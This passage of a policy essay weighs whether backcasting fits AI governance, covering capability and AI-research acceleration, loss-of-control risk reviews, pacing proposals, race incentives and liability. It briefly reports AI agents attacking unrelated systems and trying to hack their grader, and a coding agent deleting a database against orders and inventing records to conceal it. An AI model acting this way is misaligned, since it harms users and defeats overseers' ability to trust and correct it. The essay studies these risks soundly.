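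The missing evidence therefore doesn't count in favour of either side. Someone who rejects backcasting as unproven cannot recommend exploratory scenarios on the strength of their results. Newer work has not changed this much. Thorén and Vendel (2018), in *Backcasting as a strategic management tool for meeting VUCA challenges*, conclude that backcasting helps companies consider more options and become more agile, but they reached this conclusion through desk research and did not test it. (VUCA stands for volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous.)

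### Experiments on planning backward

Psychologists have tested backward planning in randomized controlled experiments, although only on individuals. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, tested whether planning backward reduces the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. In four experiments, they told some participants to plan a task from the last step back to the first, told others to plan from the first step forward, and gave the rest no order to follow. All participants then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

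| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No set order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for a date (imagined) | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing a long paper (imagined) | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project of their own, due within a month | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| A real project of their own, due within two weeks | 187 adults recruited online | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

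Backward planners expected to finish later in every experiment. The average difference was 0.39 standard deviations, which is a modest effect.

In the last experiment, the researchers also asked participants when they had actually finished, and 125 of them had completed their projects. Among these, the backward planners had predicted that they would finish 2.8 days early and finished 2.6 days early. The forward planners had predicted 3.9 days and finished 2.0 days early, and those with no set order had predicted 3.0 days and finished 1.8 days early. Planning backward almost removed the bias in participants' predictions, but it did not clearly change when they finished, since the differences in actual finishing times were not statistically significant.

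The Dutch transport study showed how early measures had to start, but the backward planners in these experiments tended to expect to start later than the forward planners, which fits poorly with the usual case for backcasting. For the imagined date, they planned to begin getting ready 157 minutes beforehand, compared with 180 minutes for the forward planners. Wiese and colleagues suggest that backward planning moved the whole schedule closer to the deadline. People who think about the deadline first may keep their estimates close to it, though the researchers doubt that this fully explains the result.

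It is also unclear whether backward planning makes people notice more obstacles. It did for the two imagined tasks but not for the real projects. The researchers' pooled estimate suggests a clear overall effect. However, the effect sizes they list for the fourth experiment are almost identical to those for the first and don't match the fourth experiment's averages.

*Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) found that backward planners were more motivated, expected more strongly to reach their goals, felt less time pressure and performed better than forward planners. The research consisted of five studies with about 300 university students, according to *How reverse planning for goals can help students succeed in school*, an article from the American public broadcaster KQED. The researchers attribute the higher motivation to clearer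 thinking about the necessary tasks, which they found mattered most when the goal was complex to plan.

That finding gives some support to Dreborg's view that complexity favours backcasting, though a complex goal for a student is one with many steps, which is not the kind of complexity Dreborg meant. Wiese and colleagues did not vary complexity, but they did check whether backward planning had a larger effect on predictions for projects with longer deadlines. One experiment gave a borderline result and the other showed no clear difference.

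The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* offers another explanation for the gain in motivation. Someone who starts from the goal takes success for granted, while someone who starts from the present has to think about what could prevent it. Wiese and colleagues expected nearly the opposite, that backward planners would pay more attention to obstacles. If the association is right, backward planning could be a drawback for people trying to prevent a disaster, because they need to think about what could go wrong.

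The gain in motivation may not extend to longer horizons. For a master's thesis, *Started from the future now we're here*, Boulton (2019) asked undergraduates to describe a vision of their near or distant future and to plan for it backward or forward. The three studies found some evidence that planning backward increased motivation for short-term visions, but none that it did for long-term ones. The results were inconsistent overall, and Boulton advises companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

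These findings don't carry over easily to societies. A student who has to write a paper knows roughly what the steps are, can take them alone and will finish within weeks. A government that wants to change its transport system needs other people to act for decades, and many of them will disagree with the goal.

The experiments also compare backward planning with forward planning, not with forecasting. Both groups had the same kind of goal but listed the steps towards it in a different order. Dreborg claimed that it helps to start from a goal instead of a trend, and an experiment in which everyone has a goal can't test that.

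### Comparing the methods directly

None of these studies gave the same problem to two groups, one using backcasting and the other using forecasts or exploratory scenarios, and compared their decisions. The transport studies come closest, because the researchers made both a forecast and a backcast of the same system. But the same people made both, and they compared the contents of the two futures, not the decisions that followed. Kok and colleagues used backcasting and exploratory scenarios together, so their results cannot show which method contributed more. Kishita and colleagues mention only a few efforts at systematic comparison in the backcasting literature, and these bring together knowledge about backcasting itself.

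The studies also do not test whether Dreborg's conditions predict where backcasting does better. A test would have to compare problems that meet the conditions with problems that do not, but researchers have mostly used backcasting where they already thought it suitable. The conditions are still reasons for choosing a method, but a planner who applies them to AI is relying on argument rather than a record of results.

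A proper test would randomly assign planning teams to four groups. Two groups would work on a problem that meets Dreborg's conditions, one by backcasting and the other by exploratory scenarios and adaptive planning. The other two would use the same methods on a problem that marginal change could solve. All teams would have a goal, the same amount of time and equally skilled facilitators. Judges who did not know which method a team had used would rate its options and first decisions. If Dreborg is right, backcasting should have a larger advantage on the first problem than on the second. An equal advantage on both would suggest that backcasting is a good method whether or not the conditions are met.

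Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that the advantage of backcasting is 0.4 standard deviations larger where the conditions hold, which is about the size of the effect that Wiese and colleagues found on predictions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of teams in each group would have to be

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 196

or 784 teams in all. Asking only whether backcasting does better on one kind of problem would take about 98 teams in each of two groups. Either number is far too large for real cities or ministries, but small teams could work on a computer model of a transport system for a day. The model could run through 40 years in minutes and show which teams reached the goal. The organisers could also change one condition at a time, for example by making cleaner vehicles sufficient or insufficient. A simulation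 would leave out most of the politics, which is what Geurs and van Wee expected to defeat their plan.

Researchers could study the politics by comparing many pairs of similar past planning projects, in which one project used backcasting and the other did not. Raters who didn't know how the projects turned out would need to judge how far each problem met Dreborg's conditions. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because planners who choose backcasting may already be more ambitious or better funded than other planners.

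## Whether current AI trends are part of the problem and must be broken

Dreborg's two most important conditions, a harmful trend and the need for major change, are distinct, because a trend can lead away from a goal even when marginal change would be enough to correct it. In the United States, growing traffic pushed road deaths up for half a century, to a peak in 1972. Seat belts, better cars and better roads then brought deaths down without any need to stop the growth in driving. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Americans drove about two and a half times as far in 2019 as in 1972, but road deaths were a third lower.

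The questions for AI are therefore whether its main trends make the problem worse and whether the equivalent of seat belts would be enough.

### Capability, computing and AI that builds AI

The first trend is that the best models are becoming more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, it gave a record score of 174 to Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this one release added more than a third of a normal year's progress. The index can show how fast capabilities are growing compared with the past, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the models are.

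Spending on computing is growing too. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93 percent of it came from data centres (Xinhua, November 2026). Companies that want to slow down are among the buyers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's list of Anthropic's recent actions, compiled by Nathan Calvin, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing and a team to design the company's own chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that these were ordinary business and came before the company's call for a slower pace.

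The third trend is the use of AI to do AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

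The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

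These numbers are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow, so better numbers may be slow to come.

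Even the low end of the range matters because better AI models seem to speed up work on their successors, a process that people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Air travel lacks this feedback, since more flights in one year do not make aircraft engineers work faster in the next. In full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei says that no model can do this yet, but that one may be able to in the near future.

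### Goal analysis for loss of control

Goal analysis checks whether marginal change could reach the goal. It is easiest to try on loss of control, because companies publish arguments about how large that risk is. A rough goal, sufficient for now, is that AI systems should not cause serious harm against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains one of the most detailed of these arguments. It concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that it has very probably not missed a severe misalignment present across all settings, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe kinds. It acknowledges that its argument has weaknesses, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger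 and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

Three METR researchers then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the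 public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, though it could have.

For goal analysis, METR's reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do very much, the capability trend is removing that reason, though this doesn't show that the risk will be high. Safeguards and alignment would then have to keep the risk low. They may be able to, but this has not yet been shown.

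METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that AI research will escape its overseers' control. It agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues from an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm just as misaligned but more capable might take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This prediction assumes that capability grows while misalignment stays the same. That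 is a reasonable way to show what the trend alone would do, but it leaves out whatever the companies learn from the incident.

The capability trend therefore leads away from the goal of avoiding loss of control, unless something else improves along with it. Its effect on harmful use is less clear, since the same model can help an attacker find a weakness and a defender repair it. For livelihoods and the distribution of power, goal analysis can hardly begin until people say what outcome they want. Faster automation, for example, makes it harder to keep present jobs but may help make everyone richer.

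### An illustrative sum

Whether marginal change is enough depends on a race between two rates, and a sum with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that the amount of work AI systems do without supervision triples every year, and that the rate of serious failures per unit of work halves every year. The number of failures then changes each year by a factor of

3 × 0.5 = 1.5

If the amount of work AI does triples each year while its failure rate halves, the number of failures rises by half every year. After five years there are 7.6 times as many failures, even though each piece of work is 32 times less likely to fail. The failure rate would have to fall by two thirds a year to keep the number of failures level. If it fell by three quarters a year, failures would fall by a quarter a year, and there would be no rising trend to break.

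Between 1921 and 1972, deaths per mile driven on American roads fell by about four fifths, but driving grew more than twentyfold, so total deaths roughly quadrupled. After 1972, deaths per mile fell faster than driving grew, so total deaths fell.

The same arithmetic shows why calling the risk "low" is only limited reassurance. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent this year (again an invented number) and stays there, the chance over ten years is about 1 percent. If it instead grows by half each year, the ten-year chance is about 11 percent, with most of that risk in the last three years.

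The calculation makes several assumptions besides its two rates. It treats failures as independent, so that doubling the work doubles the failures, but copies of one model share its faults and could fail together. It counts all serious failures as equal, although a more capable system can do more harm with each one. It also assumes that the rates stay the same for years, but a single discovery in alignment research could change one of them suddenly.

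Replacing the invented numbers would require several years of data on how much work AI agents do unsupervised, and a count of serious failures under one fixed definition, sorted by severity and by whether they happened inside or outside an AI company. It would also require knowing what share of failures the monitors catch. If monitors caught 20 percent of failures one year and 40 percent the next, the recorded number would double even if the systems failed just as often. No AI company publishes a series like this. Unlike in the aviation example, neither rate is known, and plausible values fall on both sides of the line.

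Goal analysis shows where the disagreement lies but does not settle it. Someone who thinks marginal change is enough has to believe that safety can keep improving faster than unsupervised use grows.

### The measures people propose

Many people who build AI doubt that its current trends should continue unchecked. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

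Amodei's case for slowing AI development depends on how people would use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

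In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises them:

1. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
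3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
4. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. Past certain thresholds of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

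Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law, and Amodei describes them as experiments. The company will not use a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training it, although safety and security staff can use it. It has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

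### Marginal or structural?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait per model generation absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, the waits add up to 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

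The same calculation gives a more favorable result for the proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower end of the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. This assumes that Häggström's figure of six generations is about right, but he suspects there may be far fewer.

To include the waits in the earlier illustrative calculation, suppose that a company produces a new generation every 120 days, that a wait adds its full length to this interval, and that the growth of unsupervised use slows in proportion. Suppose also that safety research still halves the failure rate each year.

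| Wait | Days between generations | Yearly growth in unsupervised use | Yearly change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 times | up 50 percent |
| 14 days | 134 | 2.7 times | up 34 percent |
| 60 days | 180 | 2.1 times | up 4 percent |
| 90 days | 210 | 1.9 times | down 6 percent |

By these numbers, a 14-day wait barely changes the trend, and a wait of two to three months roughly cancels it. The table overstates the effect of waiting, because researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, which would shorten the real delay, and people would keep finding new uses for existing models.

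Whether a measure is structural depends partly on its size and partly on whether it changes who makes the decisions. An AI company now decides for itself whether to train a more powerful model. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators give outsiders more information about that decision but leave it with the company, so they are fairly marginal. A regulator with the power to block internal training would take part of the decision away from the company, as would binding capability thresholds. Both are structural changes, though familiar ones, since drug companies and nuclear operators already work under such rules. The waiting period could be marginal or structural. A 14-day wait is a small adjustment, but an agency that can lengthen it at will controls how fast frontier AI advances.

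Anthropic's choice of a short delay is some evidence that present structures are not enough. Its chief executive recommends a legally required delay of 60 to 90 days for everyone, but the company has adopted 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Parekh notes Amodei's point that even six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A sceptic could answer that Amodei doesn't think the danger is great enough to justify Anthropic waiting longer on its own.

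### Objections, and what each of them denies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and from organisations' slower adoption of those products. Hospitals, banks and courts take up new tools slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. AI systems can therefore become much more capable without being allowed to do correspondingly more.

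They also expect ordinary means of control to work. Engineers can restrict a system's permissions, monitor it, build in fail-safes and audit it, as they do with other machines they don't fully trust, and companies have commercial reasons to avoid products they can't control. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who may develop AI, which they fear would concentrate power and leave the world more fragile. In the illustrative sum, they expect unsupervised use to grow more slowly than capability and its failure rate to fall. They mainly dispute the claim that marginal change can't work.

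Others disputed the claim that adoption would be slow. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), pointed out that many people had started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of their opponents, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides accepted that a sufficiently general and capable AI would not be a normal technology, and that it would be bad for a company to let AI improve itself explosively in secret. This leaves them disagreeing mainly about whether AI that general and capable is coming soon.

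The evidence from late 2026 weakens the argument about adoption for the AI companies themselves. Committees, liability and old software slow adoption in a hospital, but OpenAI is both developer and customer, and its agents' success rate on the longer research tasks doubled in seven months. Anthropic's report treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from outside use of its models than from use within the company. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore little protection against loss of control, though it may still give workers and regulators time to adjust.

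Another objection is that more capable AI also brings better defences. Amodei, who is not a critic of pacing, says that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones. During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and its models found a large share of them. If defence gains as much from each new model as attack does, the capability trend is no longer part of the problem. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), claiming that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created.

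The argument is strongest for software flaws, because a company can search its own code before an attacker does, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. It is weaker for loss of control, because the defending model may be of the same kind as the model it monitors and may share its faults. Someone also has to use the new model for defence before others use it for attack or to build something stronger. Anthropic's 14-day rule gives its security staff that head start, so believing in AI defences is partly a reason to support a waiting period.

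A different kind of objection is that breaking current trends would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and on that view every month of delay means more deaths. Both conditions can still hold, because a trend can lead towards one goal and away from another, as air travel does. The lost benefits do count against breaking the trends, though far more against a permanent stop than against a wait of two or three months. They are also a reason to focus on narrowing the gap between capability and safety, since spending more on safety does this without slowing AI development.

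David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported the September call for a slower pace.

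The suspicion has some basis. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. The November plan would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small firms, though it might deter some from growing large. But a rule can benefit its sponsor and still be needed, as crash tests benefit companies that make safe cars. If Sacks is right, somebody else should write the rules, but we would still need to know whether the trend is harmful and whether marginal change could correct it.

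| Objection | What it denies | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is slow and ordinary controls work | That marginal change is too little | Growth of unsupervised use, and failure rates under good controls |
| Better AI brings better defences | That the trend leads away from the goal | Whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new model |
| AI's benefits are too large to delay | Neither; it says a break costs too much | How much a given delay postpones the benefits |
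| Regulatory capture | Neither; it says these measures serve their sponsors | Who gains and who loses under the actual text of a bill |

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters most for choosing a method. If they are right, regulators can manage AI with forecasts, incident reports and gradually tighter rules, without starting from a distant goal.

### Forecasts that feed what they predict

The standard example of a forecast that strengthens a harmful trend comes from road planning. In *Roads for Prosperity* (1989), the British government justified a much larger road-building programme with a forecast that traffic would grow by 83 to 142 percent by 2025.

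Economists have tested whether new roads produce traffic. Places with more roads have more cars, but that could be because planners build roads where they expect cars. To separate the two effects, Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner, in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), used an American highway plan from 1947, railway lines from 1898 and the routes of early explorers. These influenced where interstate highways were built but could not be a response to modern traffic. Duranton and Turner found that driving on interstates grew roughly in proportion to the amount of road. Planners who build for predicted traffic will therefore see much of it arrive and will think that they forecast well.

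Many people believe that something similar happens with AI. If American companies and officials expect China to build very powerful AI, they hurry, China sees this and hurries too, and the predicted race takes place. For this to happen, the forecast has to change what people believe, the belief has to change what they do, and their rivals have to respond.

There is decent evidence that the belief is common and that people give it as a reason. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said after the White House's AI accord with the companies that "you can't do safety from second place". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach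 think such stories lock countries in, because investments have to pay off and governments have to keep their promises.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos, from Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which warns of human extinction) and the Distributed AI Research Institute (which works on the harms AI does now). They argue that all three camps treat AI's path as settled and so narrow the choices that policymakers consider. Their own reading doesn't quite support this, because they say the Distributed AI Research Institute sees AI as something people can reshape or refuse, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt or strictly regulate it. Close reading of three texts can also show only how people talk about AI, not whether that talk changed a budget or a law.

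The weak step in the argument is from belief to action, because people who give a race as their reason might have done the same without believing in one. AI companies can make a lot of money by being first, and Anthropic and OpenAI would compete for customers even if nobody had published a forecast about China. Officials may mention the race because it wins votes for spending they already wanted.

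Forecasts of an AI disaster can also help prevent it, whereas forecasts of heavy traffic rarely reduce traffic. Amodei expected self-improvement to outpace human control, so Anthropic delayed a training run and moved staff to safety work. The effect of a forecast therefore depends on what it predicts. A forecast that a rival will win gives people a reason to hurry, while a forecast that everyone will lose gives them a reason to slow down, at least if they think others will too.

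Nobody has tested whether forecasts intensify the AI race the way Duranton and Turner tested the similar claim about roads. A researcher could find times when estimates of a rival's progress changed for reasons unrelated to a company's own plans, such as a leak or a correction, and check whether the company's chip orders changed afterwards. Researchers could also randomly assign officials different forecasts of Chinese progress and ask how much they would spend and what they would accept in a treaty. Until someone does this, the claim about AI is plausible but much less well supported than the one about roads.

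Planners make a mistake if they treat a rival country's AI effort as fixed, because it depends partly on their own country's effort. An American official who takes the Chinese effort as given, for example, has no reason to find out what Beijing would agree to in return for a delay. Forecasters can guard against this by making conditional forecasts, such as what China would do if American companies waited 90 days between generations of models. Working backward from a coordinated slowdown, as a backcast does, would raise the same question.

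## Whether AI risk is an externality spread over many sectors

A company in a race has even less reason to slow down if an accident would mostly harm other people. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risk of catastrophe among AI's possible externalities, along with more ordinary ones such as higher electricity bills near data centres.

### What a developer can lose

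Suppose that an AI company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. (These numbers are invented.) The expected harm is

0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The company therefore bears 1 percent of the cost. If the release would earn $5 billion, the company gains by going ahead. It also has little reason to pay for safety. Extra testing that cost $10 billion and halved the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the company only $0.5 billion.

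The company's share depends on the size of the disaster. The table keeps the chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent and assumes that courts make the company pay as much as it can.

| Harm | Expected harm | Company's expected loss | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | 100 percent |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100 percent |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10 percent |
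| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 1 percent |

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many startups probably could not at the time, though the largest have grown a lot since. Trout concluded that the race for market share is a bigger cause of carelessness than inability to pay, which Trout had expected to be the main cause. But the largest disasters would cost far more than $20 billion, and even Alphabet could pay for only a small part of the harm.

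A race can remove the disaster from a company's calculation altogether, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In a simple version of the argument, two companies compete for a prize worth V. The winner gets most of it and the loser gets a share S. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise a disaster costs each company D. A company that invests I and goes first can expect

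π(1 − S)V − (1 − π)D − I

If it waits and its rival goes first, it can expect

πSV − (1 − π)D

The disaster does the same harm in both cases, so it cancels out. A company gains by going first whenever π(1 − 2S)V is greater than I, however large D is. With an investment of $50 billion, a 90 percent chance of safety and a loser's share of 20 percent, it gains if the prize is above about $93 billion. If it also had to pay a private penalty of $500 billion when its system proved unsafe, the prize would have to exceed about $185 billion.

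This assumes the rival would go ahead anyway and at the same risk. If one company's delay led the other to delay too, or gave either company time to make the system safer, the disaster would again count in the decision to delay. The penalty also has to apply before a catastrophe, because there may be nobody left to collect it afterwards. For example, it could apply when a company releases a system without independent safety certification.

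### Harm that developers and users already pay for

AI companies have reasons of their own to prevent many failures. Trout points out that a company that stopped its models from inventing facts would have a large advantage over its competitors. Customers can leave a careless company, and researchers can leave to join a rival, since California does not enforce noncompete clauses.

These pressures work best on failures that customers notice. Customers would hardly notice if a company cut the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This suggests that competition has not produced enough of it, although researchers may tend to favour more research. Executives would also suffer in a global catastrophe, so they presumably want to avoid one, but a person who risks everyone's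 life for a large personal gain bears only a tiny part of the total risk.

Some harm falls on users who chose the product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's database after being told to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. The customer can demand compensation or switch to another product. If customers understand such risks, they will pay less for unreliable agents, so the price will largely reflect the harm. Customers often don't understand these risks, but better information might be enough to fix that.

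Job losses fit the definition of an externality less well than accidents do. Faivre and Cen do not consider the replacement of workers an externality in itself, but they count some of its wider effects, such as the loss of payroll taxes just as more people need public support. A government can respond to these effects with taxes and benefits, though people may still want a different distribution of work and power for reasons unrelated to externalities.

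### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The victims of a cyberattack usually had no say in which AI model the attacker used. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine software that security teams designed for testing their own defences with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. One of these testing programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

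Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. They reported fewer than 200 cases of unauthorised access a month from April to June, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026), but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October. The leaks since April involved about 260 million personal records, with many people counted more than once.

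Nobody has established how much of this rise AI caused. Nippon.com says only that attackers are thought to have used AI in many of the cases. The number of reports may exaggerate the number of attacks, because one attack on a shared service can affect many companies. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026). The attack also shows how far harm can spread beyond the original target.

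Both the model's developer and the companies attacked could have prevented such attacks. The British agency says the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. Companies that neglected their security also harmed the people whose data they held. A tax or penalty on AI developers alone would not correct this second externality.

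### Liability and its limits

If courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, an external cost becomes a private one. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to a study cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), but most are about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

Liability often depends on fault, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes how much evidence this requires from victims, who may spend years in court and get nothing. Someone whose data leaked in Japan might have to show which model the attacker used and that its developer had been careless. Strict liability would remove the need to show carelessness, because a company pays whether or not it was at fault. It would not help victims when the harm is larger than everything the company owns.

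Trout and colleagues describe the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal for getting around that limit. Courts would award extra damages after a near miss to cover the expected cost of the catastrophe that could have happened. In the $100 trillion example, the company could not pay for $99 trillion of the harm. If such a system caused 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a $99 billion penalty for each near miss would make up the difference, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay it. But courts would need to know that ratio, and there might be no near misses before the first catastrophe.

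Even a company that could pay every claim might not bear the full cost of an AI disaster, because courts rarely award damages for a recession. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years if it led businesses to stop using AI and insurers to withdraw.

### Insurance and its limits

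Insurers can discourage risk before an accident by charging careless customers more, but so far they mostly don't do this for AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to these agents came from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Trout and several co-authors work for a company that insures AI agents, so they have an interest in a larger market for that insurance.

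Many insurers are now preparing to exclude the risk instead. Insurance Journal describes standard clauses that remove cover for injuries and property damage caused by generative AI. Some insurers may not adopt them, because customers could go elsewhere or pay extra for cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers cover some threats and exclude others. The paper describes the dependence of many businesses on the same few models as the most novel difficulty. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

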